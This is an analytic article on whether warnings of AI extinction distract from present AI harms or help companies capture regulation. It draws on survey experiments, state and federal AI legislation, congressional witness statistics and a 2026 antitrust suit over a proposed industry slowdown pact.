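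In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, blames the alarm on two overlapping communities: rationalists, who gather around the LessWrong forum, and effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good. She names their biggest funders as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried (since convicted of fraud). The Future of Life Institute alone received more than half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, and she thinks reporters should mention the donation when the institute lobbies for laws. She adds that newspapers have their own reason to print frightening stories. A Guardian writer said his article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases.

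The two accounts are hard to combine, because if the alarm comes from a movement that wants to stop the companies, it isn't mainly a company strategy. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, some of those executives probably believe their own warnings.

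The critics make three separate claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Extinction warnings draw public concern away from present harms.
- They displace laws about those harms.
- They help large companies shape the rules.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. The editors assumed that talking about one set of risks comes at the expense of talking about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024, the second in both Britain and the United States and the others only in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi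 registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

Participants belonged to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about AI causing a catastrophe, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

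The table shows the effect of reading about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
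| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the effects on their ratings of those harms should be negative. Only one of the seven effects is negative, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It comes from the May experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less. The June experiment didn't repeat this result, and it deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000 and each of them rated every statement instead of one per category. Its unadjusted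 p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, so a large fall in the ratings is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

People in the June experiment also rated present harms as more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

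### The time of legislators and journalists

The experiments measured only concern reported in surveys, where respondents can rate one danger higher without rating another lower. Space on a newspaper's front page and time for committee hearings are limited, so the experiments don't show whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms there.

The experiments also left out the most plausible way for a warning to displace another subject. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the space of one about a biased hiring program, so readers never see the second. The comparison group in the experiments read no headlines at all, so the headlines about catastrophe replaced nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but does not treat them as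 settling the question for institutions' agendas, funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

The evidence on institutions is thinner, but it doesn't show much crowding out. In a 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, about half of the articles on AI harms mentioned societal risks and only 7 percent mentioned existential risk. But prominence may matter more than volume. Weiss-Blatt points to the June 2023 cover of Time, which read "The end of humanity".

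The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose sevenfold in 2023, so witnesses who talked about extinction didn't necessarily displace those who would have talked about bias. Present harms also competed with topics other than extinction. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 20 witnesses spoke to House committees about users' risks, rights and protections between 2017 and 2025, while 36 spoke about finance and the economy and 49 about national security. Some of the national security witnesses may have discussed catastrophes, but extinction warnings can't explain the attention to finance.

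### Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination

After 2023, legislators passed far more laws on present harms than on catastrophic risk, which suggests that the warnings did not displace legislation on present harms.

| Subject | Laws since 2023 | How they have fared |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | At least 68 state laws in 2025, and the federal Take It Down Act in May 2025 | Platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours |
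| Chatbots | Utah's law on mental health chatbots and California's on companion chatbots in 2025, then 14 state laws on companions by July 2026 | Growing in both Republican and Democratic states |
| Discrimination | Colorado's act of 2024, Texas's act of 2025 and the EU's high-risk rules | Weakened or late |
| Catastrophic risk | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's systemic-risk duties | Mostly intact, but with no federal statute |

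Deepfake legislation is the clearest evidence against the claim that extinction warnings crowded out other harms. Congress passed a criminal law on deepfakes while passing nothing on frontier models. California's companion chatbot law, which requires companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide, came two weeks after SB 53, from the same legislature and governor.

By contrast, critics can fairly say that regulation of algorithmic discrimination, the harm Gebru is best known for studying, has done badly since the warnings of 2023. Texas legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before passing their act, according to Stanford HAI. Colorado postponed its act and then cut it back, and the EU's high-risk rules are also late.

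The warnings are an unlikely cause, though. Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, helped weaken Colorado's act through xAI's lawsuit, but he could have sued even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The delay in Brussels had mostly practical causes.

The critics have a better example in Britain. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in early 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. A year later Peter Kyle dropped bias from the work of the British institute, which Sunak had justified with a warning about extinction. But politics may explain that change better than the warnings do. Kyle made it a few weeks after Trump returned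 to office, when a British minister had good reason to avoid the word "bias".

Comparing numbers of laws rules out the strong claim that talk of extinction left legislators no time for anything else, but it can't show how many discrimination laws would have passed without the warnings.

### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. One way is to ask for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If a licence cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The other way is to weaken the rules until they require little more than the companies already do.

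Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023 looks like the first kind, but neither Washington nor Brussels created one. The laws that passed favour small companies, because SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules place their heaviest duties on a few large developers.

There is much more evidence of efforts to weaken regulation. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 weren't high-risk in themselves, according to a document that Time obtained. Mistral lobbied against the EU's binding duties in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta later opposed SB 1047. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act were weakened before they became law.

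Defenders of the warnings often cite this record as proof that the companies weren't using extinction to get the rules they wanted. It is a good reply to the accusation that they sought expensive regulation to keep competitors out, but a poor one to Kayser-Bril. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI talked about extinction and then opposed a bill meant to prevent it, which is what a company would do if it only wanted to distract people. A company that sincerely feared extinction but feared falling behind Google more would do the same.

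*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for evidence that would separate these explanations. OpenAI's agreements with departing employees, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign, suggest that the company wanted to restrict discussion of every kind of harm. If it had relied on talk of extinction as a distraction, it would have had little reason to silence someone like him. The paper also offers a simpler explanation for the investment that followed the warnings, namely that ChatGPT attracted the money and the money made people worry. However, it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

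### Who testifies and who signs

Industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has risen from 13 to 37 percent since 2017. The increase doesn't match the timing of the warnings, although the critics could take it as a sign of industry's growing influence.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–2020 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
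| 2021–2022 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–2024 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of congressional witnesses more than doubled before the pause letter and stayed flat in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, when company heads were giving their best-known warnings. It rose again in 2025, when Republicans controlled the Senate as well as the House, and the majority party chooses most of the witnesses. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but the "other" column, which includes civil society and non-profits, is slightly larger. Government officials' share fell the most. A witness count can't measure what companies say to legislators in private, which probably matters more.

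Another common reply to the capture argument is that many signatories had no product to sell. Goudarzi (2023) described the more than 350 signatories of the Statement on AI Risk as researchers, executives and other professionals. They included Hinton, who had just left Google. The critics don't accept that academics are automatically independent. In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from university groups that receive disproportionate industry funding.

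Two of the donors Weiss-Blatt names, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also had a financial interest, because both invested in Anthropic in 2021. But Tallinn has also given money to MIRI, and so has Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy. MIRI's leaders want to halt the development of frontier AI, and if they succeeded, Anthropic's shares would be worth very little.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

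The argument about the companies' motives reached a court in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay proposing that the companies slow down together. He thought the government would have to grant "a narrow waiver" from competition law for certain conversations about safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

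Altman soon added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California, on behalf of all the companies' paying users. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The subscribers argue that they pay for products that competition keeps improving, so an agreement to slow those improvements gives customers less for their money. They want an injunction and three times their losses.

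Stan notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, an executive who asks in public whether a safety agreement would be legal creates evidence against the company.

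The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, so the case doesn't threaten open letters that ask for laws.

Officials were hostile to the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a speech that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption from competition law at once, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which uses business slang for keeping competitors out, records a similar reaction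 from the administration the next month. Suspicion extended beyond Republicans, with Hanley and Rao (2026) calling the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article in the liberal Washington Monthly. Some senators were more sympathetic and had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

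Lawyers had been discussing the problem before Amodei's essay. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of competition law might stop companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly do good. An article in Lawfare suggested copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Alternatively, regulators could promise to judge honest safety research by the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it automatically, as they do with price-fixing and similar agreements.

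The companies may not need a formal antitrust waiver for much of this work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to coordinate than the debate implies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about an exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

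Sharing test results is much easier to defend than agreeing on a pace. An agreement on pace could save the four companies a lot of money on computing power and preserve their lead over start-ups, which is what Ferguson and the plaintiffs suspect. But it would be a badly designed cartel, because Meta and the Chinese developers weren't part of it and could use the time to catch up.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has repeated the companies' own warning, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements control its safety. He and Amodei fear that AI will escape human control. But Amodei thinks competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, while Rowley's clients think the law prohibits companies from slowing down together. If both claims are right, only a government can slow AI down.
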